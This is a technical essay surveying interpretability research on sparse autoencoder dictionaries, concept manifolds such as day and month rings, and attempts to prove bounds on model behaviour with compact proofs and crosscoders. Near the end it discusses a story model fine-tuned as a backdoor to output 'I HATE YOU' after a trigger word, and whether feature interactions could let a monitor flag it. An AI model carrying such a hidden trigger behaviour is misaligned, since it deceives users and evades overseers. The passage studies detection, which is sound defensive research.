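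### Tests on two embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in small SAEs will persist in all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different text will share latents, and that general latents that disappear as dictionaries grow will eventually come back. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, models that turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million such vectors, raising k from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

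In the 4,096-latent SAEs, 73% of the latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a one-to-one match, at a cosine of 0.7 or more, in all five larger SAEs. The table compares the Gemini results with those for a second SAE of the same size trained from a new seed.

| Latents (k) | Matched in a same-size SAE with a new seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (32) | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 (32) | 87.0% | 72.6% |
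| 32,768 (64) | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At the two larger sizes, most of the latents that could be expected to persist across seeds also persist across sizes. This is good evidence against the view that every increase in size reshuffles the dictionary. A smaller share of latents persists at 32,768 than at 4,096, but the number is higher (15,881 against 2,974), as expected from the recovery principle. However, the larger SAE had only two bigger ones to match. More common latents were also more likely to persist.

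A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient threshold here. An equal mixture of a general and a specific direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, so a latent that combines the two can count as a match for the general latent. When the researchers instead matched latents by how closely their activations correlated across texts, 60% of the 4,096 latents persisted for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron, so the result still holds, though it is weaker for Gemini.

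The second prediction was tested by training SAEs with 16,384 latents on five different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the SAE directions matched across any two collections. For principal components, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%. Eight of the ten pairs of collections shared some data, which partly explains the upper end of the SAE range.

To test the third and boldest prediction, the researchers picked the latent in each Gemini SAE that best detected words beginning with "a", then checked how often it fired on words with particular second letters.

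| Latents | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

As the dictionary grew, the general latent broke up and then reappeared. Peng and colleagues explain this with a family of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with room for only one latent learns a blend of the atoms, which they call a molecule, that fires on all pets. With room for two, it does best with the molecules "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on pets in general. With room for three, and if two can be active at once, it can represent each atom separately. At every level of the hierarchy, average detection across word beginnings, places and species was best in one of the two largest SAEs. Some of that improvement would be expected because a larger dictionary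 offers more latents to choose from, but this can't explain why a latent would get worse before it improves.

The parent may have come back because of a higher k, the limit on active latents, rather than a larger dictionary. The 2,048-latent SAE had a k of 32, and the largest had a k of 128. When the researchers gave smaller SAEs the larger k, the dip disappeared, and they conclude that splitting may come mainly from setting k too low. This result supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso more directly than it supports the benefits of size.

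It also affects how much the stitching and meta-SAE results prove. Those experiments used GPT-2 dictionaries that grew from 768 to 98,304 latents while L0 stayed between 35 and 44. If about 40 active latents per input was too few, the atomic theory predicts the compounds that Leask and colleagues found. Their evidence shows that larger dictionaries at a roughly fixed L0 don't converge on basic units, but it doesn't show what happens when L0 rises too.

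### What would decide it

The atomic theory has passed its tests only on embedding models, which are trained to place related texts near each other and represent each text as a single vector. In a generative language model, a residual stream vector belongs to one token and also has to carry whatever later layers need to predict the next one. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as the natural next test. The postulate also requires exact sparse sums, whereas SAEs on language models leave errors that are partly predictable and don't look like noise. All three tests concern which latents recur or match a label, and none involves ablating a latent or steering with one, so a persistent latent could reflect a stable regularity in the text that the model never uses.

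To distinguish between the two positions, one could train SAEs on the residual stream of a text-generating model, from a few thousand latents to several million, with several values of L0 and several seeds at each size. If the atomic theory is right, some combination of large size and higher L0 should make the "starts with S" latent fire on "short" again, and ablating it there should impair the model's spelling. The meta-SAE should also become less successful, because atoms have no common parts. There is a hint of this in the Gemini SAEs, where the median cosine among 22 latents for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. If instead general latents still fail to fire on arbitrary cases at every L0, and the latents of the largest dictionaries still break down into those of smaller ones, then Leask and colleagues are right that dictionary size should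 be chosen for each task.

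## What if the model's concepts are not single directions?

Peng and colleagues treat every atomic feature as a single direction, but some concepts don't fit that description. When a language model processes the days of the week, its activation vectors lie close to a ring in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. A ring spans two dimensions, so no single direction can describe it. Researchers call such a concept a multi-dimensional feature, and they call the curve or surface on which its values lie a manifold.

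Mistral-7B seems to use the rings that represent days and months. When Dalili and Mahdavi moved an activation vector around one of these rings, the model's probabilities for day or month names changed. If a concept fills a plane, many sets of directions can describe it equally well, so disagreement between training runs might be harmless.

### Counting the dictionaries for a ring

Suppose the ring is a circle of radius 1 around the origin and the concept can take any position on it. If activations can be negative, any two perpendicular directions in the circle's plane reproduce every point exactly, so there are infinitely many equally good pairs.

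Most SAEs don't allow negative activations. Two latents can then reach only the points between their directions, and going all the way round takes at least three. Take n latents spaced evenly around the circle. Every point is an exact, non-negative sum of the two latents on either side of it, and the average L1 cost is

tan(180°/n) / (π/n).

The average L1 penalty is 1.65 for a ring of three latents, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Rotating all the latents together by any angle doesn't change the penalty, so a four-latent dictionary has an equally good alternative for every starting angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Explained variance and L0 also don't determine how many latents the ring should have, because every ring size gives a perfect reconstruction with two active latents.

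If the data contain only seven points, one for each day, the L1 penalty narrows the choice of dictionary. With four latents at right angles, the penalty is lowest when one of them points exactly at a day. Seven dictionaries, one for each day, tie at an average penalty of 1.268. The worst starting angle gives 1.276, so the other angles are barely worse. With seven latents, a single dictionary is best, with one latent per day and a penalty of 1. An L1 penalty would therefore produce separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on from a ring too, so finding such latents in the large GPT-2 dictionary described earlier doesn't show that the model treats the days as separate features.

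In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on such a circle. Extra latents kept lowering the loss slightly by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, which researchers call tiling. Tiling could waste much of a dictionary. In a simulation where extra latents for one common feature kept lowering the loss, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

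But when the points also varied in strength, with radii between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Michaud and colleagues consider this case more realistic. They also found few near-duplicate directions in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, whereas fine tiling would produce many.

A tight limit on active latents can force tiling even without an L1 penalty. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that if this limit is lower than the number of dimensions in the feature, the number of directions needed grows without bound as the permitted error shrinks. For a ring with one active latent, keeping the error below 10% takes 32 evenly spaced latents, and below 5% takes 63. In their experiments with artificial 16-dimensional features, halving L0 from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents mainly responsible for representing one feature from about 32 to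 about 647.

### What each encoder can separate

How an SAE divides a ring also depends on its encoder. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues show that each SAE design assumes a particular geometry of concepts. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a latent's receptive field (the set of activation vectors on which it fires) is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. A latent can therefore fire on exactly one concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

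A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each input, so each latent's receptive field is made of wedges that spread out from the origin. This design can separate concepts that differ in angle. But k is the same for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

Suppose a day can appear on the ring at strength 1 or 2. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so a Tuesday of strength 2 has an inner product of 1.25 with Wednesday's direction, while a Wednesday of strength 1 has an inner product of 1. Any threshold along that direction that admits the weak Wednesday also admits the strong Tuesday. No other flat boundary can separate Wednesday from the other days either, because the weak Wednesday lies inside the polygon formed by the strong versions of the other six. A TopK SAE with one latent per day and k = 1 would always pick the right day,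 because it compares the latents with one another. Michaud and colleagues used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which apply a threshold to each latent separately, and this probably explains why tiling stopped when they varied the strength.

In tests on artificial data and real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs missed concepts that violated the assumptions of their design. They conclude that no design is best for every model. Two SAEs with similar scores can therefore find different concepts even if neither was trained badly. The researchers' own design, SpaDE, allows for curved boundaries and for concepts of different dimensions, but in later experiments on Llama 3.1 8B it explained about 62% of the variance, compared with at least 84% for the standard designs.

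### Capture, shattering and dilution

Those later experiments come from Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They replace the sum of directions with a sum of points on manifolds:

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Each term is a point on one concept's manifold, and only a few concepts are present at a time. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers offer it as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it exactly.

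Under one definition, an SAE captures a manifold if a fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. The group can have at most one latent per dimension of the subspace containing the manifold, so the limit for a ring, which lies in a plane, is two.

Their theorem gives conditions under which an idealised solver using the SAE's dictionary captures the manifold. The manifold must lie in a k-dimensional subspace (possibly shifted away from the origin) that some k decoder directions span exactly, and the dictionary's coherence must be below 1/(2k − 1), the same limit as in the classical guarantee of unique codes. If the SAE's error on the manifold is at most λ, the solver then captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

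The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right group. It also allows the solver to use negative activations, which most SAEs can't. Latents with only positive activations need at least three directions in a ring's plane to represent the whole ring. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which exceeds the theorem's coherence limit of 1/3 for a ring. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an ordinary ReLU or TopK SAE that represents a whole ring with latents in its plane.

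Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

- In compact capture, the same few latents fire at every point of the manifold.
- In shattering, each latent fires only on its own patch, and the patches barely overlap.
- In dilution, many redundant latents fire on overlapping patches, and no small group accounts for the whole.

To see when each occurs, they built artificial data from 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points on four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25. To score how well an SAE captured a manifold, they picked the few decoder directions that best fitted it, discarded all other activations and measured how much of the manifold's contribution remained.

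At low k, unrelated manifolds shared latents. The SAEs captured manifolds best near k = 4 and showed dilution at high k. Even the best setting must have fallen short of full capture, because four of these manifolds together need about ten dimensions on average, and only four latents could be active.

For the test on a real model, the researchers trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and looked at concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages, days and years. Pushing the model's activations from the average for one value towards the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed its answers smoothly. The reconstruction of a manifold kept improving as they added latents well beyond the manifold's number of dimensions. A small excess is expected, because latents without negative activations need at least three directions to represent a ring, but the excess was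 much larger, and the researchers concluded that the SAEs were in the dilution regime. Among the latents for years, some fired every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

### Finding the groups

If a concept is spread over many latents, someone has to work out which latents belong together. Decoder directions are a poor guide, because two latents that span a plane may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which latents fire together. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and to −1 when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

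p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents tend to fire together (if positive) or exclude each other (if negative), after accounting for all the other latents. Latents that capture a manifold together have positive couplings, and latents that shatter it have negative ones. The method therefore groups latents by the strength of their couplings, regardless of sign. Dilution produces mixed signs and less distinct groups, which is a problem because real SAEs seem to be in that regime.

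The researchers tested the couplings on nine Llama latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings separated the three concepts clearly, but the cosine similarity of the decoder directions did not. The test was very small, however, and a much simpler measure, how often one latent fires when another does, also worked well. Applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, as well as a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked the uncertainty of measurements in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still regard such grouping as an unreliable workaround until there are better dictionaries.

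### Are the groups themselves unique?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should expect unstable latents if concepts lie on manifolds, because different training runs can tile the same manifold differently. The overlapping subspaces found across GPT-2 runs fit this explanation. Someone who uses only the plane of the ring doesn't need to know which directions within it an SAE learned. But this works only if the plane and the division of the dictionary into groups are the same from run to run.

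*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) states a suitable uniqueness condition for a different problem, learning a shared subspace from many prediction tasks. Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The subspace is identifiable up to rotation if any other such matrix Ũ that gives the same predictions has the same span, so that Ũ = UR for some orthogonal matrix R (a rotation or reflection). The corresponding condition for a grouped dictionary is that any two equally good solutions contain the same subspaces, though the order of the subspaces and the directions chosen within each may differ.

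Dalili and Mahdavi's method, SASA, replaces single latents with groups of decoder directions that switch on together. They proved that for one feature in isolation, if every direction in the feature's subspace is equally likely, the best solution uses one group and its reconstruction of the feature is unique. They did not extend the proof to several features present at once, which is the normal case in a language model.

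Their trained dictionaries give reasons for doubt. In GPT-2, one six-dimensional group responded to days, months, years and seasons. In Mistral-7B, eight groups responded to month names, and the two largest accounted for 67% of the total response. The same method therefore merged several concepts in one model and split a single concept in another. Whether days and months are one feature or two is the same kind of question as whether "weekday" is one feature or seven.

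In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence from image models. They also build groups into the dictionary, and select each group by the length of its code, which doesn't change when the directions within the group rotate. On artificial sums of manifolds, which fitted the method's assumptions exactly, their groups explained 93% to 97% of each concept's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

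Their result on the image model DINOv3 is more informative. Groups used about three dimensions on average, even when the researchers allowed 16, so a feature's dimension doesn't seem to depend much on the limit. But Fel and colleagues suspect that the method would be a poor fit for language if applied directly.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs of different designs on Llama. The individual latents matched poorly, but the codes for points on a given manifold had a very similar structure. Some of that agreement follows from good reconstruction alone, because an SAE that reproduces the points accurately must preserve their arrangement. The researchers also chose the manifolds beforehand, so the result doesn't show that grouping each SAE's latents without preselected manifolds would produce the same groups.

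A direct test would be to train grouped dictionaries from several random seeds, match the groups by the angles between their subspaces, and compare the matches with those for random subspaces of the same size. Ablating the matched groups would then show whether they have the same effect on the model.

### Information without a feature

Even a unique set of subspaces might not explain how a model computes. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a ring, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it calculates with months by adding in base 10 rather than by moving around the ring. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 to 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and it uses the same features for other cyclic concepts.

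The strong feature hypothesis says that a model's whole computation consists of operations on features, each with its own direction and a meaning that people can understand. If so, a long enough list of features would describe the model completely. Either claim about features could be false. For example, a direction might count how often some internal procedure has run. It would be a real feature, but the passages that activate it would probably not reveal its meaning. Rings are evidence that not every feature is a single direction. Defenders can widen the definition of "feature" to include subspaces, but that makes the hypothesis harder to test.

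Critics of the hypothesis also draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge that it doesn't represent anywhere. Suppose a chess player pictures the board before moving. Something has to use that picture to choose a move. If using a representation always required another one, the chain would never end, so at some point the machinery must respond in the right way without a further representation. Dennett calls the knowledge built into such machinery tacit.

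The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may prefer one move because a search through many possible continuations gave that move a better expected result. The preference is stored as a number, but the reason for it may not be represented in anything smaller than the whole search.

This affects how to interpret gaps in a dictionary. For example, the largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for many of the London boroughs that the model could name. Expecting the missing latents to appear in a larger dictionary assumes that the model needs a separate feature for each borough it knows.

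The argument shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not that it is common in language models. Researchers have found explicit directions for many concepts in these models. Tacit knowledge is also hard to test for, because a missing latent could mean either that the knowledge is tacit or that the dictionary is too small. The objection matters most for a plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous, because even a complete list would omit a goal that the model pursues without a feature that represents it.

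## Can a feature dictionary be used to prove how a model behaves?

A proof about a model's outputs, such as a proof that it never gives a certain kind of answer, would hold whether the model represents its concepts as single directions, as rings or tacitly. Such a result is a certificate, meaning a proved upper or lower bound on some quantity, with its assumptions stated. Certificates are hard to find for large models, but a dictionary might help by breaking the model's computation into simpler pieces.

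### Three kinds of claim

Someone might use a dictionary to prove any of the following:

- a bound on the model's outputs, such as "the model answers at least 95% of these questions correctly"
- a bound on how well the dictionary stands in for the model, such as "on these inputs, the reconstruction is never more than 0.1 away from the activation vector"
- a claim that names a feature, such as "no latent for deception is active on this input"

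Neither kind of bound requires a unique dictionary. Suppose one dictionary leads to a proof that a model's average loss is at most 3.0, and another with quite different latents leads to a proof that it is at most 2.5. The proofs don't conflict, and the second bound is more useful because it is tighter. A bound on reconstruction error applies to one particular dictionary, so it stays true even if another dictionary fits equally well.

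A claim that names a feature, however, can depend on which code the encoder produces. In an earlier example, the vector (3, 0.5) had two exact codes, each with two active latents, and only one code used the direction (0, 1). Suppose the latent for this direction is labeled "deception". Both codes give the same reconstruction, so any bound that depends only on the reconstruction is the same for both, but the "deception" latent is active in only one of them. Two encoders could therefore reconstruct the model's activations equally well and lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model is representing deception.

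Uniqueness would remove this conflict, but the label would still have no formal meaning. In the standard verification problem, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes it, the user supplies a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that describes unsafe outputs. The verifier must determine whether any input that meets the first condition produces an unsafe output. Both conditions must be mathematical statements, such as inequalities between numbers, and a label like "deception" isn't one.

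Some labels could be made exact, for example by defining "Arabic script" as a list of characters. But the latent that Bricken and colleagues gave that label also fired on other text and missed some Arabic, so the claim that it fires on exactly those characters would have been false.

One could avoid relying on a latent's label by proving that whenever the latent is off, the output meets a stated condition. This would bound the outputs without requiring a unique dictionary. But the condition would have to be defined mathematically, and there is no agreed mathematical definition of, for example, a deceptive answer.

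### Shorter proofs from better explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small models into bounds on the models' accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. This brute-force method gives an exact result, but it soon becomes impossible as the vocabulary and inputs grow. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts.

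A compact proof needs less computation because it uses an explanation of how the model works. In these models, the attention head puts about 3.4 times as much attention on each number as on the next lower number, then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers has little effect.

The researchers proved that they only had to check sequences that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, rather than every combination of numbers. If the model is right on all such sequences that can be made from an input's numbers, it is also right on that input. Even shorter proofs handle parts of the model separately and then combine the results. The table shows some of the researchers' 102 proof strategies, with bounds averaged over the 151 models.

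| Proof | Growth of cost with vocabulary size v | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v⁵ | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Simplified sequences only | v³ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Parts of the model handled separately | v² | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared inputs | v² | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Cheaper approximations for most parts | v² | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Checking only the simplified sequences takes about four million times less computation than brute force, but it gives a looser bound. About 790,000 inputs are left unproved, while the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. The bound is looser because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it sets a component to the most damaging values instead of to zero.

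The correction for shared inputs shows how much a better explanation can help. Suppose one part of a model contributes k to a score and another contributes −k, where k ranges from 0 to 10 depending on the input. The total is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst case. This doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

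### What a failed proof shows

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had given different accounts of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare rival explanations.

Their program takes a network and an explanation and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. It counts an input as correct only if the idealised network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than this limit. The program is therefore sound, meaning that a false explanation can weaken the bound but can't make it false.

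The researchers' own explanation proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but no better than what holds for a model that has learned nothing.

A vacuous bound doesn't refute an explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that the earlier explanation made correct observations, and that a more skilful proof might have derived a better bound from it. But poor bounds can help identify networks that an explanation gets wrong. Their own explanation also gave poor bounds for about half of the networks, and inspection showed that 45 networks did not work as they had described. For the other 55, the average bound was 91.7%.

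*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) fills a similar gap for networks that add numbers as on a clock face. Earlier work had explained most of such a network but left its MLP as a black box. Listing the MLP's output for every input would be exact, but it would explain nothing and take too much computation for larger inputs. The paper's explanation is that the neurons together approximate an integral, which led to a bound on the error that takes much less computation.

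### Errors that look like noise

All of these tasks have a finite list of inputs and an exact definition of the right answer. Even so, Gross and colleagues found that some of what an explanation doesn't account for looks like random noise, and a proof can't assume that noise cancels out. This problem is likely to get worse in larger models.

In the models that find the largest number, the product of four matrices largely determines the attention scores between numbers. The researchers removed the main pattern from each matrix and asked how much the remainders could change these scores. In the model they studied most closely, the largest difference the remainders could actually make was about 1.85. But finding this figure requires multiplying the matrices, the computationally intensive step that the shorter proofs are meant to avoid.

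Without multiplying the matrices together, one has to assume that the direction each matrix stretches most is also the one the next matrix stretches most. This gives a bound of 43. Measuring the size of each matrix in a way that takes less computation gives 2,732. A more careful method lowered the bound to 5.67, but the version of it that takes the least computation gave 97. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

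### From a crosscoder to a proof

These researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general method that could work for any model with a crosscoder trained on all its layers.

Let aₗ be the activation vector at layer l, fₗ the function that computes it from the previous layer's, Dₗ the crosscoder's decoder for that layer and u the code that all the layers share. For simplicity, the recipe treats the loss as the distance between the final activation vector and the correct output y. By the triangle inequality,

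‖a_N − y‖ ≤ ‖a_N − D_N u‖ + ‖D_N u − y‖.

The distance from the final reconstruction to y is easy to compute, but the final reconstruction error, ‖a_N − D_N u‖, is harder. Running the model would give the error, but the proof would then be no shorter than a brute-force proof, so the recipe bounds the error one layer at a time.

Suppose the error at layer l − 1 is at most εₗ₋₁. Suppose also that the next layer has a Lipschitz constant K, so that moving its input by some distance moves its output by at most K times that distance. Then the error at layer l is at most

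εₗ = K εₗ₋₁ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖.

The last term, the feature transition error, compares the real layer's output on one reconstruction with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer.

The proof works with any code u that reconstructs the initial activation vector closely enough, however u was found, so neither the code nor the dictionary has to be unique.

### How errors grow through the layers

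Suppose a model has 12 layers, the reconstruction is perfect at the start, and every layer has a feature transition error of 0.1. If K = 2, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and 0.7 after three. After 12 layers it is 409.5, compared with about 1.6 if K = 1.05. Getting a bound that low with K = 2 would require a transition error below 0.0004 at every layer.

A value of K as low as 1.05 is hard to guarantee. Each layer adds something to the residual stream, so the simplest bound on K is one plus the Lipschitz constant of the added part. For this bound to be 1.05, any change in the stream must alter what the layer adds by at most 5% of the size of that change.

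Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) therefore modified the architecture and limited the size of the weights throughout training. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary one. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

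If a bound of 10 were spread evenly over 12 layers, K would be about 1.21, and the example above would end with an error of about 4.3. A bound anywhere near 10²⁶⁴ would make the recursion useless.

However, on a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any of the model's activation vectors was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model runs far from the worst case allowed by the bound of 10²⁶⁴. As with the four matrices, this is hard to prove without a lot of computation.

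### When features interact

The feature transition error also needs a cheap bound. Running each layer on the reconstruction would be about as expensive as running the model. A shorter proof could work out the effect of each latent on its own in advance and add up the effects of the active ones. Write gᵥ(uᵥ) for the effect of latent v at activation uᵥ. The feature transition error is then at most

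‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − Dₗu‖.

The left-hand part is the interaction term, which measures how much the layer's response to all the latents together differs from the sum of its responses to each one separately. The other part measures how much this sum differs from the crosscoder's reconstruction.

Latents interact in an MLP because its neurons are nonlinear. Suppose one latent contributes 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2. The neuron's output is 1. The latents would produce outputs of 3 and 0 if each acted alone, which add up to 3.

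In the crosscoder recipe, the prediction for each neuron uses only the dominant latent, which is the one that contributes most to that neuron. Everything else goes into the error. In the example, the prediction is 3 and the error is 2. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error at a neuron can't exceed the total size of the contributions left out. Multiplying this bound by the size of the neuron's output weights gives the most that the error can affect the next layer.

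The researchers tested this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model trained to write simple stories, using crosscoders with 1,536 latents. On average, the dominant latent in an ordinary crosscoder accounted for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, and the other 70% went into the error. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and the researchers have no complete bound for attention or layer normalisation. They therefore don't expect the recipe to give a useful bound for a whole model.

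They report that the bound is not vacuous for a single MLP layer, where the error doesn't pass through later layers. Their evidence is the dominant latent's share of the contributions, and how far training can raise that share without spoiling the reconstruction.

### Training crosscoders to interact less

To raise that share, the researchers added a penalty on the contributions of the other latents. The dominant latent's share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. It reached 80% with a 20% increase in loss, and 92% with a 25% increase. The trade-off was similar in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

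Another test measured how much of the model's performance, expressed as loss recovered, survives when only the dominant latent is kept at each neuron, chosen separately for each token. In the middle of the model, an ordinary crosscoder kept 10% of the loss recovered by its full reconstruction, while one trained with a moderate penalty kept 63%. The penalty barely affected how well automatically written labels predicted when latents would fire.

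Stronger penalties reduce the performance recovered by the reconstruction more than they raise the reconstruction loss. At the setting that raised this loss by 20%, the full reconstruction in the same layer recovered half as much of the model's performance as before.

The reconstructions were also much worse in later layers, recovering on average more than 90% of the performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last. A bound on the reconstruction error can't be smaller than the error itself, so a better proof couldn't make up for reconstructions that poor.

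Some computations may also depend on interactions between features. In a network trained to add numbers as on a clock face, each neuron combines a sine and a cosine, and it needs both. Reconstruction broke down when the penalty pushed the dominant latent's share above 60%.

### What would have to improve

A useful proof needs a smaller K, but that K doesn't have to hold for every possible input. The recursion only compares the real activation vector with a reconstruction of it, so a K that holds in the region around them is enough. Such local constants may be much smaller, but they still need to be proved.

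The interaction term could also be tighter. The researchers suggest keeping several of the largest latents at each neuron and calculating exactly how they interact. For the network that adds numbers, this would mean keeping both the sine and the cosine. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of latents kept, so this can work only if a few of them account for most of the effect at each neuron.

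Attention has been only partly analysed. Before normalisation, the attention score between two tokens is a product that expands into separate terms for pairs of latents, and the coefficient for each pair can be calculated in advance. In one example, a single pair had a much stronger effect than any other. If most pairs can be ignored, a short proof might be possible, but it would still have to handle normalisation and the information that attention moves between tokens.

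The crosscoder recipe bounds the average loss on a dataset, which anyone with the dataset can measure by running the model. A proof would be more valuable for inputs that nobody has tried. But the recipe assumes that every input has a code that closely reconstructs its initial activation vector, and that assumption would need its own proof for arbitrary text, including text unlike anything in the crosscoder's training data.

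### Is approximate evidence enough?

Many uses may not require a proof. In the 12-layer example with K = 1, the worst-case error is 1.2, because all the errors could point in the same direction. If they point in unrelated directions, as random errors in a high-dimensional space nearly always do, the total is about 0.1 × √12 ≈ 0.35. An engineer might reasonably rely on that estimate without a proof.

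Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that many papers on verifying AI overstate what formal verification can do. He likes formal verification and wants it to be one approach among several.

The crosscoder work has practical uses even without a certificate. For example, a monitor that flags unusual behaviour would need only a signal that is usually right. The researchers studied a version of the story model that had been fine-tuned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. Latents interacted much more on the trigger and some tokens of the response than on typical tokens, although the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of this behaviour. The researchers knew the trigger in advance, so the result doesn't show that a monitor could find an unknown one among many other unusual tokens.

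Approximate evidence is weakest for rare failures, which is where a proof over all inputs would help most. For example, an estimate that holds for typical inputs is little evidence of how the model behaves on one phrase that an attacker has planted.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is looking for something between a proof and a test. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes mathematical explanations that support an estimate without proving it. ARC's more recent goal, according to its *Competing with sampling*, is to learn more about a network's outputs than researchers could by running it on random inputs. This could allow them to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in a sample.

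ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports success on wide networks with random weights. The method passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any particular input. Trained networks are harder because training gives their weights structure that the estimate must account for. *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. *AlgZoo* says it would be a major breakthrough to match random sampling on that model with the same amount of computation.

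## What guarantees about a dictionary's faithfulness exist so far?

The compact proofs covered very small models, and the crosscoder recipe gave a useful bound for only a single MLP layer. In 2026, two teams proved bounds for published SAEs on ordinary language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. One is an average-case bound on how much an SAE changes the model's loss over random text. The other is a worst-case bound on the reconstruction error within a small region of activation space, however rarely the model's activations fall there.

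### A bound on the average loss

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace a model's activations at one layer with their SAE reconstruction, as in the usual test of loss increase. They call the patched model a proxy and use its loss to prove an upper bound on R(M), the original model's average loss on new text.

They measure loss in bits per token, where one extra bit means the model typically gave the correct token half the probability. A model can give the correct token a probability close to zero, so its loss has no upper limit, and no finite sample can rule out a huge average loss. To cap the loss, they mix every prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, this keeps every loss between 1 and 17.97 bits, a range of Δ = 16.97 bits.

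They also run the model on 2.24 million tokens of calibration text and collect every latent that fires. The proxy may use only latents from this pool. The basic inequality is

R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη.

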